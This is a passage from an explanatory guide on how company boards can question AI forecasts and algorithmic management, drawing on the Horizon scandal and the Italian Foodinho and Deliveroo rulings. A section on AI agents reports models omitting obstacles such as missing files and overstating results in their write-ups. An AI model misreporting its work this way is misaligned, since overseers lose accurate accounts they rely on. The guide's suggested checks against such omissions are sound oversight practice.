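| Choice of quantity | What exactly does the system predict, and over what period? | A one-sentence definition, and how it differs from what the board wants to know |
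| Model building | Which assumption matters most, and how does a simple average compare? | The main assumptions, the comparison, and the value at which the decision changes |
| Validation | How did the model do on unseen cases, and were they like ours? | Test results with an error range; a side-by-side comparison of the test cases and the present ones |
| Live use | How will we know if it stops working? | Dates for comparing forecasts with results, a threshold for review, and a named owner who can suspend use |
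| Summary | What conditions or doubts did the summary leave out? | The original analysis, the analysts' own caveats, and whether AI wrote the summary |

A board doesn't have time to ask all these questions about every forecast, but the break-even calculation helps it choose which forecasts to question. If the bank's proposal would still have made sense with only half the income kept, an error in the 95% forecast would hardly have mattered.

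### Which question exposes the flaw

A director could ask several good questions about the bank's proposal and still miss its flaw, which is that the analysts built and tested the model only on closures of branches that had another branch nearby. If she asks whether the data are accurate, she will hear, correctly, that they are. If she asks about validation, the analysts can report that they built the model on 30 of the past closures and tested it on the other ten, where it predicted that the bank would keep 95% of the income and the bank kept 94%. They can add that the error was never more than four points. These results don't show how accurate the model would be for a town with only one branch.

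A director can expose the flaw by asking whether the branches in the test were like the ones the bank now wants to close. A good answer would compare the two groups by distance to the next branch, age of customers, share of business accounts and year of closure. If the typical distance is 600 metres for one group and 14 kilometres for the other, the problem is clear without statistics. NACD lists using an algorithm outside its intended cases as a cause of harm from AI, along with poor data, technical flaws and human error in development.

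The 80% is only a guess at how much income the bank would keep. But the board would know that nobody has tested the assumption behind the €12 million and that the gain disappears if the bank loses a quarter of the income. The analysts could then look for closures by other banks in towns with one branch.

Comparing two groups of customers helps only if someone thinks to check the right difference. The groups might look alike in age and income but differ in some other way that matters. It is therefore worth asking the people who run the branches, as well as the people who built the model, how the customers differ.

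### Horizon: how a board came to accept "robust"

The best-documented case of a board failing to test claims about a computer system concerns Horizon, accounting software that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon was not AI, and in one respect it was easier to check than a forecast about branch closures would be. Someone can trace a branch's transactions to find out whether money is missing, but a forecast can't be checked against the outcome until later.

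The Post Office's Horizon system sometimes showed losses that had not happened. According to the *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew this before the system went into use. Postmasters, who ran most of the branches, began complaining almost at once. The Post Office still treated Horizon's data as always accurate, and between 2000 and 2013 it used the data to prosecute people. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses.

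The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its findings on the board. In July 2026, its chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the other five volumes of its report were still some months away, and in mid-November its website still offered only the first. The fullest analysis of the board so far is *Report 2 for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (Dawson and Steward, 2024), by two governance experts whom the inquiry instructed. They studied three episodes of their own choosing, using a selection of the evidence. They give opinions, not findings of fact, but they quote the board's papers and minutes at length.

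These documents show that directors did ask about Horizon. In 2010 the board was uneasy about calling the system robust despite the complaints, so the managing director asked the head of product and branch accounting, Rod Ismay, to look into it. Ismay concluded that Horizon was robust. He later told the inquiry that his paper was "a summary of existing conclusions, not a fresh investigation".

In January 2012 Les Owen, a non-executive director of the Post Office, asked for assurance that the postmasters' claims reported in the magazine *Private Eye* had no substance. Susan Crichton, the head of legal, answered that the parent company's internal auditors had examined the Horizon system, that the accounting firm Deloitte had reviewed their reports, and that the audit was very positive. She added that the Post Office had won every criminal prosecution in which it used evidence from Horizon.

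Owen asked a good question but got a poor answer. The prosecutions proved little about Horizon, because the Post Office had won them by presenting the system's data as reliable. The minute does not record what the auditors tested or whether anyone had traced a disputed loss to its cause. The external auditor, Ernst & Young, was more critical, however. Its audit for the year to March 2012 found that the controls over changes to the IT systems and access to them were ineffective. It had reached the same conclusion the year before, so that warning almost certainly existed when Owen asked.

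The Institute of Directors' *The Post Office Scandal* (2024) describes a meeting in 2011 at which an Ernst & Young partner told Alice Perkins, the Post Office's new chair, that Horizon was a risk to the audit. Her notes include the words "does it capture data accurately". She told the inquiry that she lacked the language of IT and "didn't know how to weight this information", and that she did not believe she had discussed the meeting with the other directors. The question in her notes needs no technical language, but Perkins seems to have lacked a sense of what would count as an answer, which training could plausibly teach.

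### How "so far" disappeared

In 2012 the Post Office appointed Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to review the alleged problems. Its interim report of July 2013 was only eight pages long, plus appendices. Second Sight said it had "so far" found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it described two defects that had produced wrong balances at 76 branches. It also reported serious difficulty in getting data from the Post Office, and investigators who often tried to recover money without first finding out why it was missing.

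The report's finding was provisional and based on limited data. Within days, the Post Office's draft press statement said the report confirmed that no systemic problems had been found, and quoted the chief executive, Paula Vennells, as saying that it gave cause for confidence in the system. Vennells gave the board much the same message. She spoke of "anomalies", after asking colleagues for a milder word than "bugs".

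The directors had the full report and a four-page paper from management, which listed the possibility that some convictions were unsafe. According to the minutes of 16 July, they mostly criticised how managers had handled the review. They asked about insurance and whether the review exposed the Post Office to claims of wrongful prosecution, but not whether such claims might be right. Dawson and Steward think the two documents contained enough to alert an engaged director.

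The word "systemic" probably did a good deal of harm, because a fault need not be system-wide to create a false loss at one branch. Tim Parker, who became chair in 2015, told the inquiry that the system was doing "millions of transactions" while "a few people" complained. This is a poor argument for trusting the losses it reported. Suppose software shows a false loss at 20 of 10,000 branches and is right about the rest, which makes it 99.8% accurate. If money is really missing at another 20 branches, half of the losses investigators see are false. The same problem applies to any system that picks out rare cases, such as one that flags staff for dismissal. A board should ask how often the flagged cases turn out to be correct, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to this.

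Better questions might not have been enough. In July 2013 an outside lawyer, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu employee who had given expert evidence in prosecutions was an unsafe witness, but the board never received the advice. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office blamed poor procedures and its legal team's failure to grasp the importance of the advice, and denied any deliberate attempt to keep it from the board. In 2016 Parker kept a critical review from the other directors because the general counsel had told him that sharing it could make the company lose its legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. The IoD reports that people in its working group thought directors should usually be able to see such advice, since it is given to the company.

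### When an AI agent reports on its own work

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It might open the bank's files, run the calculations and write the paper for the board. The paper contains the agent's own account of its work, which may leave things out or make the work sound better than it was.

"Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

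In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and that the models' write-ups overstated the results.

Neither report is about board papers, so they do not show how often an agent's paper would mislead directors. But an omission could matter. Suppose the bank had also closed 12 rural branches some years before the merger, and the file on them would not open. An agent could build its forecast from the other 40 closures, arrive at 95% and write a paper that looked complete but never mentioned the file.

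Asking the agent whether it is sure would be a weak check, because the same model produces both the work and the answer. A second copy of the model may make the same mistake. The Post Office had a similar problem when it asked the law firm Cartwright King to review past prosecutions, some of which the firm had handled itself.

It is better to compare the agent's account with something the agent did not write. A log kept by other software can show which files the agent opened and which failed. KPMG expects boards to look for clear audit trails of this kind. Someone can also rerun the main calculation from the original records. The easiest check for the bank is to ask its property department how many branches it has ever closed. If the department says 52 and the paper uses 40, someone has to explain why 12 closures are missing from the paper.

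### What directors can leave to specialists

In their guidance for boards, KPMG and NACD agree that directors can leave most of the technical work to others. KPMG says directors do not need to become "deep technology experts", and NACD says they do not need a deep understanding of how AI operates. But KPMG also wants boards to have "technical fluency", and neither guide defines exactly where fluency ends and expertise begins.

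As a working rule, a director should understand whatever could change her vote. In the bank's case, she should know what the system predicts, which past cases the forecast is based on, how they differ from the present ones, how large the errors were in testing, and at what point the closures stop being profitable. She should also know what validation and drift mean and who is responsible for the model. Specialists can handle the choice of algorithm, the code, the calculation of the error range, the security of the database and the detailed legal analysis. But if they disagree about something that affects the decision, she needs to understand the disagreement.

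*Empowering AI Leadership*, the World Economic Forum's 2019 toolkit for boards, offers a way to record who oversees, approves, decides, recommends, advises, carries out the work or is merely kept informed for each activity. At the bank, the data team might carry out the lineage work, a separate team might recommend whether the model is fit for use, and the board might approve the closures and oversee the monitoring. The toolkit is old and has no specific guidance on agents, but the exercise is still useful because it reveals activities that nobody has been assigned.

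Specialists are least reliable on matters between their fields. Dawson and Steward found that the Post Office commissioned plenty of expert advice on Horizon but had difficulty knowing what to do with it. They describe technology and law as separate "black boxes" within the company. Managers treated Horizon's faults as a question of whether the technology was robust, and did not work out what those faults meant for people convicted on its data. A director could have asked about that connection without reading code or knowing criminal law. At the bank, where the analysts know the model and the property managers know the map, it may take a director to ask both groups about the same 30 branches.

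## Judging a system's goals, fairness and effects on people

A forecast can be accurate and still support a bad decision. Even if the bank's forecast about its 30 branches is right, an 80-year-old customer without a car might end up 14 kilometres from the nearest counter. The €12 million gain leaves out her difficulty because the system counts only the bank's income and costs. Whether to close her branch anyway is an ethical question that the directors cannot leave to the analysts.

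### What the system is told to maximise

An AI system that plans or allocates needs an objective, which is a quantity it tries to maximise or minimise. Hickman and Petrin (2021) point out in *Trustworthy AI and Corporate Governance* that choosing the objective takes ethical judgement, because it determines how the system trades one person's interests against another's. Their example is a law firm that says it values its employees' health. If the firm meant this, it would build that value into its software, and would probably have to accept smaller profits, more staff and lower targets for billable hours.

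An objective can sound responsible and still have unfair effects. A carmaker might program a self-driving car to minimise the company's legal liability. Hickman and Petrin cite the worry that such a car would be more likely to hit people on low incomes, who have less money to sue with and would receive less compensation for lost earnings.

A director can ask management to state the system's objective in one sentence, and then ask who is affected but not mentioned. Delivery software might minimise the average time per order, which leaves out the riders' safety, their unpaid waiting and the customers in remote streets. The company can turn some of these omissions into limits, such as a maximum number of hours on the road. It can measure others and report them to the board alongside the figure the software improves.

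It also matters who chose the objective. Hickman and Petrin cite the legal scholars Enriques and Zetzsche, who warn that managers who control a system's design will probably choose one that suits them. A board has particular reason to ask who chose the objective when executives' bonuses depend on the figure the software maximises.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose a company uses a tool to flag poor performers among its 1,000 staff, of whom 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. The groups might be men and women, or day and night workers. In each group, 10% of the staff actually perform poorly.

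| | Group A | Group B | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Poor performers flagged | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Good workers | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Good workers wrongly flagged | 36 (5%) | 27 (15%) | 63 (7%) |
| Flags that are right | 64 of 100 (64%) | 16 of 43 (37%) | 80 of 143 (56%) |

The tool is right about 917 people, so management can truthfully tell the board that it is 91.7% accurate. As with Horizon's false losses, overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. Management can also truthfully say that the tool finds 80% of poor performers in each group. Directors could not tell from either figure that a good worker in group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, or that most of the people flagged in group B are good workers. To find this out, they have to ask for figures on each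 kind of error in each group.

They should also ask how anyone knows who the poor performers are. The example assumes this is known, but a real company usually has only its managers' ratings. If managers underrate night workers because they seldom see them, a tool built on those ratings will repeat the mistake, and testing it against the same ratings will make it look accurate. Amazon had a related problem with a recruitment system it began using in 2014, which favoured men because the data behind it was imbalanced.

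### Choosing between standards of fairness

At least three standards are reasonable for this tool. It could find the same share of poor performers in both groups, give good workers in both groups the same risk of being wrongly flagged, or produce flags that are equally reliable for both groups. It currently meets only the first standard.

The best remedy is better information about group B. If the analysts could cut the wrong flags there from 27 to 9 and still find 16 poor performers, the tool would meet all three standards. But they may not have the data to do this. A quicker remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging anyone in group B. Suppose this also cuts the wrong flags to 9, but the tool then finds only 10 of the 20 poor performers. Good workers in both groups would run a 5% risk of being wrongly flagged, but the tool would find 50% of poor performers in group B and 80%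 in group A, so equalising one measure would make another unequal. The company could also equalise the risk by accepting weaker evidence in group A until the tool wrongly flagged 15% of good workers there too, but this would harm another 72 people in group A and help nobody in group B.

The conflict is harder to escape if the groups really differ in how many people perform poorly. Let *p* be the share of a group who perform poorly, *d* the share of them that the tool finds, and *w* the share of good workers it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

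*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

With *d* at 80% and *w* at 5%, a flag is right 64% of the time in a group where 10% perform poorly, and 80% of the time where 20% do. The tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but its flags are more reliable in the second. To lower that reliability to 64% while still finding 80% of the second group's poor performers, the tool would have to wrongly flag 11.25% of its good workers, compared with 5% in the first group. As long as a tool finds some poor performers and wrongly flags some good workers, nobody can adjust it to meet all three standards for two groups with different shares of poor performers. Hickman and Petrin quote Tim Harford's conclusion that any rule for treating measurably different groups "will end up looking unfair, if not by one measure then another".

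Which standard should come first depends largely on what happens to the people the tool flags. If they are offered coaching, a good worker who is wrongly flagged loses an hour or two, while a missed case leaves someone without help. Finding the same share of those who need help in each group then seems most important. If flagged workers lose their jobs, the risk to good workers matters much more. Analysts can calculate the effects of each option, but they cannot calculate how many missed cases are worth one wrongful dismissal. That is a value judgement, which a board can make in the same way it decides how much financial risk to accept. The board should record the standard it chose, the reason, and how large a gap between the groups would make the company stop using the tool. It also needs legal advice, because using a different cut-off for each group may itself be unlawful discrimination.

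### Riders, rankings and the right to a review

Italian courts and regulators have examined these questions in systems that manage delivery riders. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the system that Deliveroo's riders used to book shifts. According to Nardocci (2021), this was the first time a national judge had found such a system discriminatory. Deliveroo ranked riders by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times, and higher-ranked riders could book first. The court objected that the ranking treated a rider who was ill or on strike like one who had not bothered to come. The same rule applied to everyone, but it put riders with good reasons for absence at a disadvantage.

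Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery service Glovo, used a similar "excellence score". In the first version, work in high-demand hours counted for 35% of the score and the customer's rating for 15% (Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*). In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million over its management of 19,000 riders (Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms*, 2021). According to GRC World Forums, the company had no procedure for riders to reach a human being or contest a decision. The authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because it was not open about the algorithms managing about 8,000 riders (IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy*).

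The authority investigated Foodinho again after a rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. An employee disabled his account, and the system then automatically notified him. The company said this was an error. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the newer score. In Florence, 45% of it depended on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on work in high-demand hours and 5% on missed shifts. The high-demand hours were generally Saturday and Sunday evenings, so a parent without weekend childcare would struggle to score well. Riders with high scores chose their shifts first, and in Rome and Milan some shifts filled up every day, so a low score could cost a rider work. In November 2023 a court in Palermo had already found every part of the score discriminatory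 except the customers' ratings.

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where it allows them, as it can when a contract makes them necessary, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Foodinho argued that its staff were already involved, and submitted an expert report to prove it. Garante Privacy rejected the report for reasons that any director could follow:

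- The experts had found 198 manual changes across Italy in a week. This was far too few for a system that managed thousands of riders, and the staff had only altered scores and shifts that the system had already assigned.
- To show that people closed riders' accounts, the experts had searched only for records containing an operator's email address. That search could not have found an account that the system had closed by itself.
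- They had judged the staff's workload from 3,768 closures in less than ten months. The inspection found 6,369 for the whole of 2022, and another 53,861 cases in which the company had blocked an account.

Riders could object to their customer ratings, but they could not see which customer or order a rating came from, so they had little evidence to support an objection. Foodinho did not tell the authority how it handled these objections or what the outcomes were.

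A board can ask for that information without any technical knowledge. It should know how many people asked for a review, how many decisions changed, how long the reviews took, and whether the reviewers had the authority and the facts to reach a different result. A sample of the explanations sent to staff is also worth reading, to check that they give workers reasons they can respond to. A worker who learns that she was flagged for missing four deadlines in March can reply that she was on sick leave, which she could not do if she were given only a score of 0.71.

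A decision may still count as automated even if a manager signs it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that an automated score can itself count as a decision if the person who receives it relies decisively on it.

One of the authority's findings should worry the board of any company that uses another company's software. Foodinho's platform belonged to its Spanish parent and stored a second rating for every Italian rider, which was fixed at 4.5 and not used in Italy. Foodinho did not learn that this rating existed until the inspection.

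Garante Privacy fined Foodinho €5 million and ordered it to offer a proper review, train the reviewers, and let them disregard the algorithm's result. The authority held it against Foodinho that the company had made no significant change since the first decision. It later gave the company another 90 days to comply, according to Centro Diritti Umani.

In February 2026 Foodinho came under judicial control, in which a court-appointed administrator works alongside the management. Prosecutors in Milan accused it of exploiting its riders, who number about 40,000 in Italy. To have the control lifted, Foodinho proposed a minimum of €3 per delivery, which it said would bring riders to at least €14 an hour. The prosecutors opposed the plan in August because of how it defined an hour (Il Post, *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario*, 2026). They had examined the work of about 26,000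 riders in June and concluded that the company's method counted only 71.4% of the time riders were logged in, because it left out the wait between deliveries. At that ratio, a rider earning €14 per counted hour would earn about €10 per hour logged in. The prosecutors also called the pay algorithm completely opaque to the workers. Foodinho maintains that practically all riders would reach €14 an hour.

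The prosecutors also wanted Foodinho to hire its riders as employees. In September a judge refused to order this, saying it was a matter for a labour court (Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l'istanza del pm* (2026)), and the prosecutors appealed (Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026)). The prosecutors' allegations remain disputed, but the argument over the hour is a good example for directors because a board that saw only "average pay per hour: €14" would not know that the figure depended on a choice about waiting time.

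### Uses to refuse

It is sometimes better to reject a use of AI than to try to improve it. The EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, say that human oversight can include deciding not to use a system in a particular situation. They also suggest that people in the company bring critical concerns about AI to the board.

Foodinho's use of facial recognition shows what a board might consider. The company asked riders for selfies to stop them from lending their accounts to other people, a practice linked to illegal exploitation of workers. The aim was respectable, but the company admitted that the check could not prevent account lending, and a rider could hand over the phone after passing it. Foodinho had also switched the system off for more than seven months because faults might have blocked riders unjustifiably, and its deliveries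 had continued. Garante Privacy banned the use because no law allowed it. Even if the law had allowed it, a board would have had good reason to refuse a system that collected sensitive data, could wrongly stop people from working, did little to achieve its purpose and was evidently not essential.

Directors can also refuse only some uses of a system. In the staff example, they might allow the company to use flags to offer coaching but not to select people for dismissal. Only 37% of the flags in group B are correct, so dismissing people because of them would be very hard to defend.

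### Whose interests count

How much the 63 wrongly flagged workers should matter to a director depends partly on whom she thinks she serves. On the shareholder-first account, directors run the company for its owners, while contracts and employment law protect the workers. Its defenders argue that directors who answer to several groups can use one group's interests to excuse neglecting another's, so no group can hold them to account. On the stakeholder account, directors should also consider workers, customers and others the company affects. Its defenders argue that these people also contribute to the company's success, and that weighing several interests is an ordinary part of judgement.

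Both kinds of director would object to dismissing 63 good workers, since the company would lose their skills and have to replace them. They would differ more over the 27 in group B. A shareholder-first director would worry about the unequal burden mainly because it could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, while a stakeholder director would count it as a harm even if it never cost the company anything.

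Shareholder-first and stakeholder directors differ more when AI replaces people. If software can lawfully take over the work of 200 call-centre staff and save money, a shareholder-first director has little reason to hesitate. A stakeholder director might still approve, but would first want to hear from the staff and know whether the company could retrain them or introduce the software more slowly.

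*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts the law in common-law countries into four models. In Australia, Ireland and South Africa, the statutory duty to act in the company's interests does not mention workers, though directors may consider them. British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders while having "regard to" employees' interests. Canada and New Zealand expressly allow directors to consider other groups, although New Zealand's government has proposed repealing its provision. Indian directors must act in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, whose interests the statute does not rank.

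In practice these models differ less than their wording suggests. Courts are reluctant to second-guess how directors weigh competing interests. Employees can rarely enforce the duty themselves, though South African law lets trade unions bring a claim on the company's behalf. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a British board that replaces staff with AI is probably safe from challenge if its minutes show that it gave employees even cursory consideration. The law therefore leaves most boards considerable freedom to take either view.

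Salazar would reduce that freedom. He proposes giving directors a duty to help assess algorithms that manage workers before the company uses them. Directors would have to disclose how the systems work, negotiate over them with the workers and correct them where necessary. He accepts that this would be expensive at first, but expects shareholders to gain in the medium and long term.

The Foodinho case gives that expectation some support, because the company changed little after its first fine and then received a larger one. But it is weak evidence about displacement. Replacing the call-centre staff might well benefit shareholders in the long term too, and the staff would still lose their jobs. Directors who think this loss should count need to say so, because it may not reduce profits.

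### Are ethics principles too general?

The EU guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. Hickman and Petrin largely agree with the common objection that such lists are too general to decide a case. For example, the guidelines tell companies to involve affected workers, but not what to do if those workers oppose a system that would make the company more efficient. The guidelines also do not specify which of the three standards of fairness in the staff example to use. A company could therefore sincerely endorse all seven requirements and keep using the flagging tool unchanged.

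Hickman and Petrin reply only that the guidelines are a useful starting point until there are more specific laws. The Italian decisions suggest a better reply, that a general principle can decide a case when someone compares it with detailed facts. The legal right to contest an automated decision is nearly as general as anything in the guidelines, but the data protection authority used it to reject a company's complaints process because riders could not tell which order a bad rating came from. However, the authority could inspect the company's systems and fine the company, while a principle that a board adopts voluntarily has no such enforcement.

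Directors can make up for some of this by turning each principle into a rule that a system could fail. A principle such as "We treat our staff fairly" rules out almost nothing. For the flagging tool, the board could decide that good workers in one group may never run more than one and a half times the risk of being flagged of those in another, that management must report the risk for both groups every quarter, and that nobody loses a job because of a flag alone. People can reasonably disagree about the limit of one and a half, but the tool would fail the rule because good workers in group B run three times the risk.

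## Deciding when to accept, question or override a recommendation

A board that has examined the data and goals behind a recommendation can still err by accepting bad advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or by rejecting good advice, which they call under-reliance. Anyone can eliminate over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting it all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people use AI, therefore argues that tests should count both the AI errors people catch and the correct output they leave alone.

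Researchers differ on whether under-reliance or over-reliance on AI is the bigger problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes over-reliance as often the more dangerous. Both may be right, since the rarer error can do more damage. Which error should concern a board more depends on how good the system is and how much harm each error would do.

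### Habits behind the two errors

Automation bias leads people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives aviation as a setting where both occur. The second error is harder for a board to notice. If a scheduling system's monthly report contains no alerts, directors may never ask why sick leave has risen.

The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement even when a system does better. Seeing the system make one mistake can be enough to cause this. Yet a system that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten recommendations, so a board that abandons a system at the first error will probably abandon a good one. A more useful test is whether the error will recur. If a sales forecast missed because the model had no data on towns of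 that kind, it will probably miss again in similar towns, whereas a miss caused by a freak flood is little guide to the next forecast.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure one sees. Researchers measure the weight a person gives to advice by dividing how far their estimate moved towards it by the initial gap between the two. If a director expects the bank to keep 75% of the income from its closed branches, reads a forecast of 95% and settles on 85%, she has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.5.

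In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. That can be reasonable, because honest, independent advice generally deserves about half the weight. The experts did better overall with the AI, but the study also found a 7% rate of automation bias, where wrong advice made an expert abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make such cases more frequent, but it increased the AI's influence and the size of the resulting errors. A board that gets important papers moments before a meeting, as Star's directors once did, puts itself under the same time pressure.

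The order of board papers also matters. In an experiment with product reviews, *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary swayed people more when they read it before the customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. The experiment studied shoppers rather than directors, but it may be relevant to boards because their papers usually open with the summary.

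Boards are also prone to deference because directors decide as a group. If seven directors each noticed 40% of bad recommendations, independently of one another, all seven would miss only 3% of them. If six of them wait for the chair to speak and then agree, the board notices only the 40% that the chair notices. Real boards fall somewhere in between, since directors read the same papers and tend to miss the same things. However, independent judgment also leads to more mistaken objections. If each director wrongly objects to 5% of good recommendations, 30% of good recommendations will draw at least one objection. When only one director objects, the board should therefore question management before rejecting the recommendation.

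### When review makes decisions better

Let *p* be the probability that a system's recommendation is right. Reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct recommendations. The final decision is right if the advice was right and survived the review, or if it was wrong and the reviewers corrected it. The probability of a right decision is then

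*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Without review it would be *p*, so review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*

The left side is the errors that reviewers remove, and the right side is the errors they add. The table shows the result for reviewers who catch 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 5% of correct advice. The last column gives the share of errors they would have to catch to remove at least as many as they add, with the 5% held fixed.

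| System's accuracy | Accuracy after review | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | 12% |
| 80% | 84% | 20% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 92.25% | 95% |

The same reviewers raise accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when the system is right 70% of the time, and lower it slightly when the system is right 90% of the time. They are equally careful with both systems, but the better one leaves fewer errors for them to catch and more correct advice for them to override by mistake. Their corrections and mistakes cancel out when the system is right about 89% of the time.

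The formula is simplest for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer. If there are many options, reviewers may replace one bad decision with another, so *c* should count only the errors they correct. As a system improves, the easiest errors to spot probably disappear first, which would lower *c* just when reviewers need it to rise.

Boards can still benefit from having some of a good system's recommendations reviewed, because *p* is an average. Imagine that a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 concern familiar cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and 20 concern unfamiliar ones, where it is right 70% of the time. Overall it is right 90 times. If the reviewers in the table check everything, the total falls to 89.5. If they check only the 20 unfamiliar cases, it rises to 91.7. The reviewers do less work and get a better result, provided that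 someone can tell which cases are unfamiliar. For the bank's 30 branches, distance to the next branch would have shown this.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) objects to judging people by results alone, because someone who blindly follows an accurate system will score well without telling good advice from bad. The objection is fair, but someone who cannot tell the difference will do worse by overturning advice at random than by following it. Choosing which recommendations to scrutinise is itself a use of the informed human judgement that Justice Lee called for in the Star case.

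### When one error costs more than the other

The formula treats both errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If accepting bad advice costs *a* and blocking good advice costs *b*, review is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*ca* > *pfb*

If a system is right 90% of the time, the reviewers in the table will stop bad advice in 4% of cases and block good advice in 4.5%. Review is worthwhile if accepting bad advice does at least an eighth more harm than blocking good advice, before counting the reviewers' time.

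Blocking a sound plan would cost the bank the €12 million a year that the closures would bring. If the bank kept only 60% of the income, the closures would lose it €9 million a year. Over a single year, review would save €360,000 on average and cost €540,000, so the board would do better to accept the plan without review. But the board can reconsider a blocked plan the following year, whereas closed branches are hard to reopen. If a mistaken closure lasts five years and costs €45 million, the average saving from review rises to €1.8 million, more than three times its cost.

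Human review can also cost more than it saves. Suppose a security system recommends switching off online payments for an hour when it detects an attack. A false alarm costs €50,000 in lost sales, and ignoring a real attack costs €5 million. With the same error rates, human review would save €2,000 per alarm and cost €225,000. The company should let the system act and examine the alarms afterwards. The board doesn't take part in individual decisions, but it should know that managers have made this choice and what the two figures are.

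Costs that do not appear in euros, such as the harm to a worker whom a company wrongly dismisses, belong in *a* too.

### What people do without special training

The formula doesn't give the values of *c* and *f* for real people. None of the experiments here measured them for a board, but several tested other professionals who had no special training in supervising AI.

The participants closest to directors were the more than 300 managers and executives in an experiment that Harvard Business Review published in 2025. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that they looked at a recent chart of chipmaker Nvidia's share price, made a private forecast, and then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident than those who talked to peers, and their forecasts were less accurate.

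One share is a weak test of accuracy, because a single price movement can make an optimist right or wrong. The shift towards optimism is the more useful finding, and the chatbot may have caused it. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2024) collected GPT-4's forecasts for 9,959 combinations of share and month, and the average forecast was a gain of 2.2% in the next month, or about 30% a year. However, the executives may already have been overconfident. The same paper cites surveys in which executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, and the ranges contained it only 36% of the time.

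*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which the AI's advice was sometimes discriminatory. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. They then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals 12 pairs of these people and asked them to choose one from each pair, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third of them had no AI, another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with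 the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help, as the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following every recommendation would have earned most of them significantly more. They therefore made both errors, rejecting much advice that would have earned them more and absorbing the bias they were supposed to stop. The stakes were only around €5 each, so professionals might take more care over a real job or loan.

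In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and none said they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on the outcomes of their decisions. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, and directors, unlike them, can set the guidelines. But if staff defer to their employer in this way, a board that praises fast hiring and never mentions wrongful rejections is already influencing how they will supervise the software.

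Reviewers do much better when they can check the advice against something. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking default judgments, which courts give when a defendant fails to respond. The people were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement when they worked alone, but with its help they were more accurate than the AI alone on most requirements. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, so *c* was above one half. Each requirement is a narrow question, which probably made the errors easier to find.

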